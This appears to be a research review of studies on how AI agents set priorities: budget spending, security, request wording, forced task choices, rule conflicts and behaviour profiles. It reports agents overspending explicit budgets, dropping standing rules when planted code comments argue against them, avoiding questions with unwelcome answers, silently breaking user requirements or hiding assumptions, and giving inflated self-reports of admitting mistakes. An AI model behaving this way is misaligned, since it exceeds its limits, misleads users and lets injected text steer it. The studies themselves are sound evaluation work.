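On the easy tasks, the researchers tested three models with budgets of 90, 240 and 480. All three spent more as the budget grew, though the tasks had not changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average spending rose from 116 to 248 units, and it used deep research on 19.4% of tasks, up from 1.4%.

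Some of this could reflect a value judgment. The value of the information from deep research depends on how much a right answer is worth to the user, which a budget does not specify. An agent that never buys deep research behaves as though its user cared much more about saving money than about the answer, while one that buys it needlessly may be treating the user as someone who wants extra certainty.

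But neither agent was consistent enough for these explanations to work well. GPT-5.4 let its average spending on easy tasks rise from 34 to 90 units, which a purely thrifty agent would not have done. Gemini exceeded its budget on 99% of the easy tasks in the main experiment, and no sensible weighting of certainty justifies breaking an explicit limit. One of GPT-5.4's failures also looks like bad planning. The question asked which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to, and the budget was 480. The agent tried local and web searches, spent 228 and gave up. Adding deep research then would have brought the total to 488, so the earlier searches had left too little budget for the one that would have found the answer, Marvel.

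Wu and colleagues ran each model only once per task at each budget. Researchers could test thrift more directly by telling the agent what a right answer is worth, raising that amount, and seeing whether the agent starts to pay for research.

### Goals the user leaves out

According to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), software engineers who raised security concerns in interviews still left security out of their first prompts to AI coding assistants and treated it as something to check in review. The incentive model predicts that agents will neglect goals such as security if their training mostly rewards code that works.

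*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 307 programming tasks written in plain language, each with two hidden sets of tests. One set checks whether the program does its job, and the other checks whether particular attacks on it fail. The table gives the share of Python programs that passed every test of each kind. The last column multiplies these two shares to show what share would pass both sets if passing one were unrelated to passing the other.

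| System | Function | Security | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% | 23.7% |
| OpenHands (GPT-5.4) | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Slightly more programs pass both sets of tests than the last column predicts. We would expect fewer if models were sacrificing security to make programs work, so the low figures for passing both are not evidence that they do. Some tasks are harder all round, however, which could hide a small sacrifice. In C++ and JavaScript, GPT-5 passed the full security tests more often than the full functional ones. The harness also affects how agents divide their effort. Codex and OpenHands ran the same model, but OpenHands spent over half its actions on chores such as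 listing directories in an empty workspace.

The security failures mostly looked like incomplete work. In nine of ten sampled failures to control input, the program contained a check that did not stop the attack. Patir and colleagues conclude that models know about security but don't apply that knowledge thoroughly enough.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested the effect of stating the goal by having Claude Code write programs for 59 of the same tasks, with and without relevant security requirements from a manual Farinha had written. The share passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% with the requirements. Of the 33 programs that had failed without them, 23 passed with them, so the model was able to avoid most of the failures. The share passing every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%, and the share passing both rose from 20.3%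 to 30.5%, though these last two changes could be due to chance.

This result still doesn't show that the agent had ranked security low, because the requirements supplied information as well as emphasis. Telling the agent only that security matters would test the effect of emphasis alone. Patir and colleagues also chose attacks that should fail in any setting, so no sensible user would want the programs that let them through. A value judgment is easier to see where the right level of security depends on the user. On a second benchmark, one program shaped by Farinha's requirements failed a functional test because it rejected the password "pass1" as too short. A bank would probably want that check, but someone building a quick demonstration might not.

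Users also leave out qualities other than security. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied improvements that don't change what a program does, such as clearer documentation or simpler logic. They took 188 tasks from real changes to open-source Python projects. They described each improvement in general terms but didn't reveal the 92 rules used for scoring, so the goal was only partly stated. At most 70.0% of any agent's valid outputs passed the checks that the program still worked.

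For the outputs that passed, Xue and colleagues measured the rise in the percentage of rules the code satisfied. Claude Code gained 7.4 points on documentation and Codex gained 6.8, compared with 8.0 for the original developers. Both gained slightly more than the developers on handling errors and on using up-to-date libraries. All eight systems gained less than the developers on logic, with gains of 0.0 to 1.3 points compared with 1.5. The comparison favours the developers because the researchers kept only those developer changes that had raised the score.

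These figures more likely reflect difficulty than priorities. Each task had one target, so an agent never had to give up simpler logic to write better documentation, and the figures don't show which it would put first. Rearranging a program's logic can break it in a way that adding a comment can't. When the work spread across several files, Codex's gain on logic fell from 1.5 points to 0.4, while its gain on documentation stayed at 6.8.

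### How the user writes

The wording of a request can also affect how much of it an agent completes. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles and checked that each version still asked for the same thing. For example, "Delete the last email from Ana" might become "I would be grateful if the most recent email from Ana could be deleted."

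On WorkBench, a set of 90 simulated email tasks, GPT-5.6-terra completed 90.7% of the original requests. Rewording the requests formally lowered that rate by 12.2 points. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks the agent never started, as the share with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. Casual wording made no clear difference. On another benchmark, the same model's success rate was 52.7% with the original wording. Formal wording lowered it by 13.9 points, and hinting at the request instead of stating it lowered it by 22.4 points. Two other models also did worse with formal wording on that benchmark, though the drop for one of them, Kimi-K2.6, was small enough to be due to chance.

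The most plausible cause is that the agent misses the instruction. Formal versions usually kept the main verb of the original but often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in the example about Ana, so an agent might treat a request as a remark. Caution could contribute, since the share of tasks with unwanted changes also fell, from 8.9% to 4.8%. But an agent that simply required clear permission before acting should have treated the same request more consistently.

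People who write formally because they were taught that blunt orders are rude will find more of their requests unfinished. The effect is much the same as if the agent considered them less important, though nothing in these results suggests that it does. Chen and colleagues also applied grammatical features of four varieties of English. Features of Indian English cut success on the second benchmark by 14.7 points but had no clear effect on WorkBench, while features of Singapore English lowered scores on both. A program inserted these features as densely as it could, so scores would probably drop less for real speakers.

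### Swapping the goals

A better test of whether an agent neglects a goal because it ranks that goal lower would use two equally hard and equally important goals and vary the order in which they appear. Suppose an agent must add two features to a travel company's website but has too few tool calls to finish both. One feature protects customers' data and the other speeds up searches. The experimenter would first run each feature alone, as Wang and colleagues did with their problems, and adjust them until the agent finished both equally often with the same number of tool calls. The request would state that the features matter equally. It would list privacy first in half the runs and speed first in the other half, and the experimenter would also swap the style of wording and the amount of detail between the two features.

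Let $u$ be the share of runs in which a feature stays unfinished, with P for privacy, S for speed, and 1 or 2 for its place in the request. The effects of content and of place are then

$$E_{\text{content}}=\frac{u_{P1}+u_{P2}}{2}-\frac{u_{S1}+u_{S2}}{2},\qquad E_{\text{place}}=\frac{u_{P2}+u_{S2}}{2}-\frac{u_{P1}+u_{S1}}{2}.$$

If an agent leaves the second feature unfinished 60% of the time and the first 20%, regardless of which feature comes first, the place effect is 40 points and the content effect is 0. Such an agent plans badly. If it leaves privacy unfinished 60% of the time and speed 20%, in either order, the content effect is 40 points and the place effect is 0, so what it neglects depends on the content. This design also measures how much work the less favoured goal loses, which letting an agent pick whichever task it likes does not.

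A content effect could still come from a mistaken belief, for example that the privacy feature will take longer, so the experimenter should tell the agent that both features take equal work. The experimenter could then add to the request that privacy matters twice as much as speed. If the agent neglected speed instead, it would have shown that it can plan according to stated priorities, and its earlier choice would look more like a default ranking.

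The closest existing experiment reverses which goal the agent is told to favour, but doesn't make the goals compete for a shared budget. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a standing rule and then 12 programming requests. One version of the rule required passwords in the code itself, for convenience, and the reverse version forbade them, for security. Comments in the code argued against whichever rule applied. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the convenience rule more and more often as the session went on, but seldom broke the security rule. In a similar test of speed against security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed rule in every run by the ninth request, while the other two models hardly ever broke it. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, however, favoured usefulness over privacy, exporting users' records without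 anonymising them when comments argued that this would make the data more useful.

Here the violations did depend on the content, which is better evidence of a ranking than any of the budget tests provide. But the arguments may not have been equally forceful, because a warning about fines for breaching privacy law is hard to match with a complaint about lost accuracy. The rules were also explicit, so agents that broke them were disobeying instructions rather than deciding something the user had left open.

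The experiment also makes it harder to attribute insecure code to a low regard for security. Haiku 4.5 disobeyed an instruction for the sake of security once comments in the code had mentioned the subject. Yet Patir and colleagues found that only 18.8% of the same model's Python programs passed every security test. Models may leave security gaps in ordinary programs because nothing in the task alerts them to a particular attack.

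## Tests that force a choice between tasks or goals

An agent that runs out of budget leaves something undone, but it may not have chosen what. Researchers can force an explicit choice by offering a model two tasks and letting it do only one. The model must carry out the task it picks, so its answer has a consequence. A related design puts two goals in conflict within a single task. For example, an agent may be able to protect customers' data only by making the data less useful.

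### Pick a task, then do it

Economists like choices with consequences because a person who misreports their preference gets the option they like less. This argument is weaker for language models, since nobody knows whether a model loses anything by doing the task it ranked lower. Requiring the model to do the task it chooses at least makes the question about what it will do next.

For *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues ran three forced-choice experiments on 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two work assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. They wrote A or B on the first line and then started work. (The researchers cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens to save money,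 but the models didn't know this would happen.)

To rank the questions and assignments, the researchers used Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. If one option leads another by $d$ points, the model should pick it with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

### Dull work

The short-or-long experiment used three tedious tasks (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The longer version always had twice as many items as the shorter one, ranging from 10 versus 5 to 160 versus 80 for most tasks. Each model made 900 choices.

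A model might prefer short tasks of every kind, so Wang and colleagues measured how much more it did so when the work was dull. For each kind of task they fitted a curve

$$P(\text{shorter})=\sigma(a+b\log_2 T),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens that the shorter version takes and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. They averaged this probability over the model's usual range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious work and 50% of the time for creative work would have a gap of 0.3.

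The models usually avoided long tasks more when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the 0.58 could be chance with so few models. More capable reasoning models chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones.

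Wang and colleagues consider this aversion to tedium surprising, because companies train models to do dull work and customers pay for it. But the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, had right answers, so a list of 160 conversions gave a model more chances to make a mistake than a list of 80. A model trained to give correct answers might therefore choose the shorter list even if it had no aversion to tedium. Offering models a choice between short and long sets of puzzles, which are interesting but easy to get wrong, would help separate the two explanations.

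### Leisure and unwelcome answers

For the experiment with questions, the researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write about anything, then had another model write a question that could have prompted each piece. For example, an essay on fungi led to a question about what makes fungi so special.

Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments scored well below average for all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which means that a model would choose the top category over the bottom one 97% of the time.

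"Leisure" may be too strong a word for this. A question about fungi is also a request to explain a concept, and models often chose such requests anyway. Models also wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest, and models may be more likely to choose text that resembles their own. The researchers reduced this risk by giving the model-written questions some of the bad grammar and missing capitals of real ones, but a fairer comparison would include model-written questions in the other nine categories.

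With a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 15 features while holding the others constant. Models preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful (+204 points) and avoided risky ones (−120) and explicitly obscene ones (−463). They also avoided questions where the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough to reduce its chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question from 50% to about 14%.

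The researchers call this covert sycophancy because the models avoid having to say something unpleasant, rather than openly flattering the user. Models also preferred questions with a distressed tone, so they weren't simply avoiding emotional subjects. Still, a model might avoid questions with unwelcome answers because it predicts it will answer them badly. The labels are also uncertain, since the main results use each model's own judgment of which answers would be unwelcome, and the models agreed only moderately (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement).

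If the same disposition affects research, an agent assessing someone's business plan might put off looking for similar businesses that failed. The experiment doesn't show that it would, because a model in the experiment could always turn to another question, while an agent assessing a plan has a client waiting for the answer.

### Shared tastes in work

Models tended to favour assignments from professional, scientific and technical services, and to avoid those from real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. Manufacturing and health care ranked near the middle. The models agreed less about sectors than about types of question: the median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for types of question.

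More capable models also had more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles among the questions became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the weaker models produced cycles because they kept choosing the option in the same position, and leaving out the models that did this most weakened the correlation to −0.60. On the work assignments, the correlation that remained after the same exclusion could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, preferences were stronger in more capable models once the researchers had removed the effect of position.

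A consistent ranking isn't necessarily good for users. Someone who runs a letting agency would presumably rather have an assistant with no opinion about real estate. But they aren't asking the model to choose between real estate and a chemistry problem, so its preference would leave them worse off only if it affected the work.

### Order and wording

The order of the options had a large effect on some models. Given two work assignments it otherwise rated equally, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first with odds of 257 to 1, while Sonnet 4.5 would pick the second with odds of about 40 to 1. GPT-5.4 favoured the second by only about 1.6 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated its effect separately, so order can't explain why models prefer technical work to real estate. But the ratings of the most affected models depend on the few choices in which the content of the tasks outweighed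 their order.

Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation, because each experiment used a single form of request. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes a small test with five wordings, two ways of answering and 12 tasks, which the models didn't have to do. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured and disfavoured the same tasks whether they answered freely or filled in a fixed form, but the strength of some preferences changed substantially.

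The character a model is playing can change which tasks it prefers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern in the internal activity of two models that predicts which tasks they will choose. Harmful tasks normally scored lower on this pattern than harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model was playing an evil character.

The documents a model is trained on can also change its choices. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI, then gave them forced choices between tasks that would benefit different parties. The original model preferred helping its user to helping a third party, with a strength of 1.57 on the study's scale. In copies trained on documents about exploitative users, the preference fell to 0.15. The pattern was less clear in a second model.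 These results suggest that a forced choice measures a model's disposition under particular training and instructions, which is still what a user of that model needs to know.

### Does a model work harder at what it prefers?

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. In separate sessions, the models saw pairs of tasks and chose one from each. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other.

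The ratings also correlated with the overall quality of the result, as judged by another model (0.33), with apparent effort (0.31), and with the length of the answer (0.18).

These figures don't show that choosing a task makes a model try harder at it. Nahum and colleagues stopped each choice session before the model began the chosen task, and measured effort in sessions where it had no choice. The correlations also compare different tasks. One task was to count from one to a billion, which a model can't finish and rates as unappealing. A model could therefore rate a task low and do it badly without the rating causing the bad work. Telling the model that effort would make no difference did reduce effort and quality, but that is close to an instruction not to try hard.

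A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the outcome that the model's work could lead to. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. That outcome was one the model had ranked either high or low.

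Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no more than chance would explain. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. When models were simply encouraged to do well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. But work that would fund a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor.

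Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a similar difference between models' choices and their performance. Five models' preferences among 72 potential recipients of donations almost perfectly predicted which ones they advised users to support, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they liked less. But when a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, a preference for that recipient changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and not always in its favour. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, although they had too few runs to detect a small one.

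Both studies concern who benefits from the work, so they do not rule out that a model could do dull work carelessly. They do make it less likely that a consistent ranking acts as a general motive. The results on advice may be more relevant to an agent's smaller decisions, because choosing which source to open or which subtask to begin means selecting among options, as recommending a charity does.

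### Rules that oppose security or privacy

Goals can also conflict within a job. Saebo and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a standing rule and put comments in the code that argued against it, ranging from friendly suggestions to warnings of legal trouble. They tested convenience against security, speed against security, and the usefulness of data against privacy. They tested every rule and its reverse, both with and without the comments. They ran each condition ten times with the requests in random order, so later requests were no harder on average than earlier ones.

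In the baseline runs, which had no comments, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to export full customer records. With comments favouring privacy, it broke the rule nearly every time, and Haiku 4.5 also moved strongly towards privacy. When the rule itself required privacy and the comments favoured usefulness, both models almost always obeyed the rule. Only Grok gave in to these comments, and it told the user that it was doing so.

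Results for the speed rule show how much the asymmetry depends on the model. GPT-5 mini did not deliberately break the rule in any run at the first request, but was breaking it in every run by the ninth. All of Grok's violations came from one of its ten runs.

Some violations were probably unintentional. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly broke the convenience rule even when no comments opposed it, but a second model that checked for signs of intent did not find that they had planned these violations. The rise in violations over a session is also hard to interpret. The rule stayed in the agents' instructions throughout, so they hadn't lost it in a summary, but an agent that has broken a rule once can copy its own earlier code. Ten violations in one run are therefore weaker evidence than one violation in each of ten runs.

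### Fault or sound judgment

Whether GPT-5 mini behaved badly by protecting the records is disputed. Saebo and colleagues treat such departures as a weakness. An organisation can't rely on an agent that follows a rule at first and later drops it, and anyone able to edit the files could make it drop a legitimate rule by inventing a security concern. The instructions also stated that the company had authorised the export of full records, and the agent had no way to disprove this.

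Other researchers treat obedience as a fault when an agent recognises a danger and proceeds anyway, because it has failed to use what it knows. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes how o4-mini reasoned that a user's instruction would let anyone on a computer read and change certain files, noted a safer setting, and then did as the user had asked. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 acknowledged a safety concern but went ahead on the grounds that the user had requested it.

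The reasoning about inductive risk explains why both positions are attractive. Suppose a comment warns that exporting full records is now illegal, and the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that the warning is genuine. If a wrongful export would be 20 times as bad as needlessly anonymising the data, departing from the rule has the lower expected cost when

$$20p>1-p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{21}.$$

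So a warning with a 5% chance of being genuine would be enough. That caution is sensible in a workplace where people are honest, but it also lets someone control the agent with a barely believable comment.

Stopping to ask avoids most of this problem. With $p=0.1$, the expected loss is 2 from obeying and 0.9 from departing, while asking might delay the work by a few minutes. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) counts an agent as safe if it refuses, warns the user and asks for confirmation, or stops and explains the danger. An agent is unsafe if it works towards a harmful result without raising concerns, or if it follows instructions it finds in code comments instead of the user's request. By that standard, silently obeying and silently disobeying would both be faults in the export case. Saebo and colleagues counted refusals as neither compliance nor violation, so their rates don't measure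 how often an agent stopped to ask.

Asking the user also has limits. In one *V³AST-Bench* (2026) case, a user wanted customers' support files to be downloadable without a login because staff needed links that worked for anyone. The agent recognised that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. But the user had already given a reason for the change, and some users would resent having to defend it. According to the benchmark's analysis, harness instructions to keep working until a task is done can also override an agent's decision to stop. An apparent preference for obedience may therefore come from the engineer who wrote those instructions.

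### Conflicts the request does not mention

Saebo and colleagues spelled out their rules, but an agent can also face a conflict that nobody has pointed out. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks with an unstated conflict between two values. In such a task, an agent organising a family party might have to choose between respecting one relative's wish to stay away and still trying to bring everybody together. The tasks take place in 394 simulated environments with working tools. The values come from 28 psychological questionnaires and theories, and human psychologists checked every task.

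Each task came with two model trajectories, one favouring each value, and a list of behaviours that would distinguish them. A language model scored the agent's own trajectory from 0 to 2 on each item. The score for a value is

$$A=10\times\frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{2\sum_k w_k},$$

where $y_k$ is the score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is that item's weight. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three equally weighted items would give a 5. The value with the higher score in a task counted as the agent's priority there, and the researchers combined these results into a ranking.

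The 14 models tested had similar rankings. Among everyday life values, loyalty to family had the highest average score, 7.54, and privacy the lowest, 3.59. Privacy was in the bottom two for every model. Among moral values, loyalty averaged 8.01 and purity 5.04. Exceptions included GPT-5.4 Mini, which ranked purity second and care last.

The everyday values come from the Life Values Inventory, in which privacy means having time alone. This may be why the result for privacy seems to contradict the coding experiment, where Haiku 4.5 broke a rule in order to protect customers' records. The word "privacy" may cover two unrelated dispositions, since an agent can care little about someone's solitude and a lot about their personal data.

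Models may also agree for reasons unrelated to their values. If the behaviours that count towards family loyalty are easier to perform than those that count towards privacy, every model will seem to put family first. The psychologists' checks reduce this risk, but an uneven test would also produce a shared ranking across 14 models.

The harness matters too. Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in four harnesses and found that a model's score for the same value varied by more than a point in 74% of 93 cases. Some of this must be noise, because the study's roughly 60,000 runs amount to about one per model and task, and each of its 332 values appears in about 26 tasks on average. If an agent's score on a task had a standard deviation of 3 points across identical runs, its average for a value would differ by about 1.2 points between the highest and lowest of four equivalent harnesses.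 Noise is less likely to explain larger changes, such as the rise in GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity from 4.08 in a simple ReAct loop to 8.48 in Codex. The researchers could also push the models towards a chosen ranking, and instructions stored as a skill in the harness did this more successfully than a prompt.

### From choosing tasks to ordering subtasks

A model's preferences between separate tasks may not predict how it prioritises subtasks within a job. A model that prefers explaining fungi to recommending a hotel won't necessarily neglect the hotel when a user asks for one. Unlike separate tasks, the subtasks of a job serve the same user, some have to come before others, and skipping one may spoil the result.

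Some evidence suggests that preferences change as the setting becomes more like real work. In the small test with 12 tasks, a model's rating of two tasks in sequence was only loosely related to the sum of its separate ratings. Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated pairs of those same tasks below it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's earnings and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks with tools, and found markedly different priorities between the two formats.

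A direct test would use the same two activities in a forced choice and within a single larger task. An experimenter could first make a model choose between checking the cancellation terms of 40 Lisbon hotels and describing the city's neighbourhoods. The experimenter would then ask an agent for a travel guide that needs both, with enough budget to finish, and record which it starts with and how many of the 40 hotels it checks. If models that avoid the checking in the forced choice also cut it short when writing the guide, the forced choice would have predicted a behaviour that matters to users.

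The order of the items in the request would need to vary, as in the test with two website features. *The Default Trap* (2026) applies this control in the middle of a job. It gives a customer-service agent the same list of orders or flight reservations in its original or reversed sequence, changes nothing else, and measures whether the agent's next step changes.

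## Behaviour profiles, self-reports and records of tool choice

When someone asks for a meal plan or an advertising budget, the agent decides whether to ask a question first, how much to search and which doubts to mention. In everyday use, it seldom faces a forced choice between two tasks or two values. Researchers can build a behaviour profile by recording an agent's decisions over many ordinary tasks and counting how often it makes each one. The profile describes what a user is likely to encounter, but it can't show why an agent has a habit, because the researchers observe the behaviour without varying its possible causes.

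### Twenty-three habits

Song and colleagues built AgentHabit, the benchmark that supplied the earlier example about a child's tablet, without starting from a list of habits to look for. They had eight models do 17 tasks three times each, producing 408 trajectories. They based the tasks on common types of request to Claude, leaving out software engineering. In one task, the user wanted to cut a heating bill without letting a flat with a three-month-old baby in it fall below 20°C. A language model played the user and revealed certain facts only if the agent asked.

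Three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading the trajectories and noting how the agents differed, and three language models did the same. They proposed 716 ways to describe the differences, which the researchers, with a model's help, merged into 23 "axes". Each axis covers one aspect of behaviour and has a fixed set of labels. For example, the axis for the number of web searches has labels for none, one to three, four to eight, and nine or more.

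For the missing information axis, the judge must find the first missing fact that could change the result, then label the agent's first response to that gap. Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon asks for a three-day itinerary without saying whether they will have a car.

| Label | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Ask about the car, and plan nothing that depends on it until the traveller replies |
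| Proceeds and asks | Give an itinerary and ask about the car as well |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Give an itinerary and state that it assumes a car |
| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Give an itinerary that needs a car without mentioning this |
| Omits dependent content | Leave out how to get around, without asking or explaining |

A sensible traveller could want any of the first three. Asking and waiting favours a plan that suits the traveller over one that arrives quickly, so a model that reliably does this is making an implicit value judgment. The last two look more like faults, because hardly anyone would want an agent to hide an assumption from them.

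### How models differ

For the main benchmark, Song and colleagues had 18 models do 86 new tasks three times each. A language model then labelled all 4,644 trajectories on every axis, with the agents' identities hidden. GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often did not.

The same families differed when a user's requirements could not all be met. One of the original 17 tasks asked for a fixture list for an eight-team league in which each team plays every other team once, using two pitches over ten Saturdays. The league needs 28 matches, but the pitches have room for only 20 if each hosts one match a day. GPT and Claude models, again with exceptions among the smaller ones, generally explained such conflicts and offered an alternative that would work. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often gave an answer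 that broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. A league organiser given such a list might not notice the problem until the season had started.

Some of the other differences could suit different users. Qwen models and Claude Opus 5 searched the web more than GPT and Gemma models did. More searching would help someone who wanted a detailed travel report but waste the time of someone who wanted a few quick ideas.

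To compare whole profiles, Song and colleagues defined the similarity of two models as

$$1-\frac{1}{23}\sum_{a=1}^{23}\frac12\sum_k\left|p_{ak}-q_{ak}\right|,$$

where $p_{ak}$ and $q_{ak}$ are the shares of the two models' trajectories that received label $k$ on axis $a$. If one model asks and waits in 60% of tasks and states its assumptions in the rest, while another asks and waits in 20% and states its assumptions in the rest, their similarity on that axis is 0.6.

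The average similarity between models was 0.80. The three GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93 with one another, and the Qwen and Gemma families averaged 0.91 each. The Claude models averaged only 0.77, with a particularly large difference between Opus and Haiku. Someone who switches from Opus to Haiku to save money may therefore also change how the agent works.

### How stable the profiles are

Song and colleagues tested whether a model's profile depends heavily on the choice of tasks, which would make it of little use. They built a profile from a random 10% of the tasks, about nine of them, and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the other 90%. The closest match was the same model 80% of the time and a model from the same family 99% of the time. A single task was enough to identify the model 42% of the time, compared with less than 10% for guessing.

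These figures show that models have recognisable habits, but not that the habits matter. One of the 23 axes measures the use of emoji and other decorative symbols, which could help identify a model without revealing anything about its priorities. All the agents also had the same instructions, tools and simulated user. Their habits might change in another harness, as the value scores that Dong and colleagues measured often did.

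The labels are fairly reliable, but many are judgment calls. Three people independently labelled 17 trajectories on all 23 axes, which gave 391 cases. At least two of them agreed in 364 cases, and the automated judge chose the majority's label in 83.5% of these. The 83.5% excludes the 27 cases in which all three people disagreed. On average, pairs of labellers agreed only 63% of the time.

The judge, itself a Qwen model, labelled Qwen models as hiding their assumptions more often than it did most GPT and Claude models. If it favoured Qwen models, the true difference would be larger than the one measured.

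### Habits compared with human values

Many researchers describe models using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. Song and colleagues compared this approach with their own on 408 further trajectories from 17 new tasks. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models had produced each trajectory, and tested it on tasks it had not seen. It was right 92.2% of the time using their 23 axes, 87.2% using an earlier study's list of 46 agent actions, and 72.8% using ratings of how well each trajectory fitted Schwartz's values. Guessing would have been right half the time.

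The comparison favours the 23 axes, because Song and colleagues derived them by looking for differences between the same eight models, whereas Schwartz's list describes differences between people. If the models have similar values, as the shared rankings in Agent-ValueBench suggest, even a perfect measure of values would have difficulty distinguishing them. Tasks about heating bills also give an agent few chances to favour tradition over benevolence.

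The judges' disagreement is a more serious problem for anyone describing agents in terms of values. Agreement between judges was 0.38 for Schwartz's values and 0.72 for the 23 axes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that asks a question before making a plan could be showing respect for the user's independence, concern for security, or conformity to its instructions, and a judge has to guess which. Judges can more easily tell whether the agent asked and waited, and a user can work out the habit's advantages and disadvantages from that label.

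If a general value such as caution caused many habits, those habits should tend to occur together, but knowing a trajectory's label on one axis reduced the uncertainty about its label on another by only 3.4% on average. Because the task also affects each label, this calculation could miss a common tendency visible in a model's averages. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for such tendencies, using statistical methods from psychology to reduce many features of real trajectories to a few underlying factors. It reports that models' profiles on these factors shift between generations, so a user can't assume that an upgraded agent will work like its predecessor.

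### Asking the agent about itself

Asking an agent about its habits would be much easier than collecting thousands of trajectories. Song and colleagues turned each axis into a multiple-choice question about what the model usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do. They asked 14 models each question ten times, shuffling the options. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest match rate, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 34.8%, barely above chance.

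The table shows some of the largest differences between the models' answers and their behaviour.

| Behaviour | Answers reporting it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Qualifies its main conclusion | 100% | 31% |
| Openly admits a mistake when correcting it | 96% | 23% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91% | 16% |
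| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently from one draft to the next | 68% | 27% |

The first three rows seem to describe a good assistant, but the models also over-reported the unflattering behaviour in the last row. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a model that does something in 60% of tasks could correctly report it as typical all ten times, which would count as 100%. This can't explain the answers about admitting mistakes. All 14 models reported admitting mistakes as their typical behaviour (one tied it with another answer), but it was the most common behaviour of only one model.

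The models' answers also described other models almost as well as themselves. On average, a model's answers matched the most common behaviour of the other 13 on 48.7% of the axes, about two percentage points less than for its own behaviour. Most of the self-reports therefore seem to reflect general knowledge about AI assistants and little that is specific to the model answering. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the axes and other models' on 31.8%.

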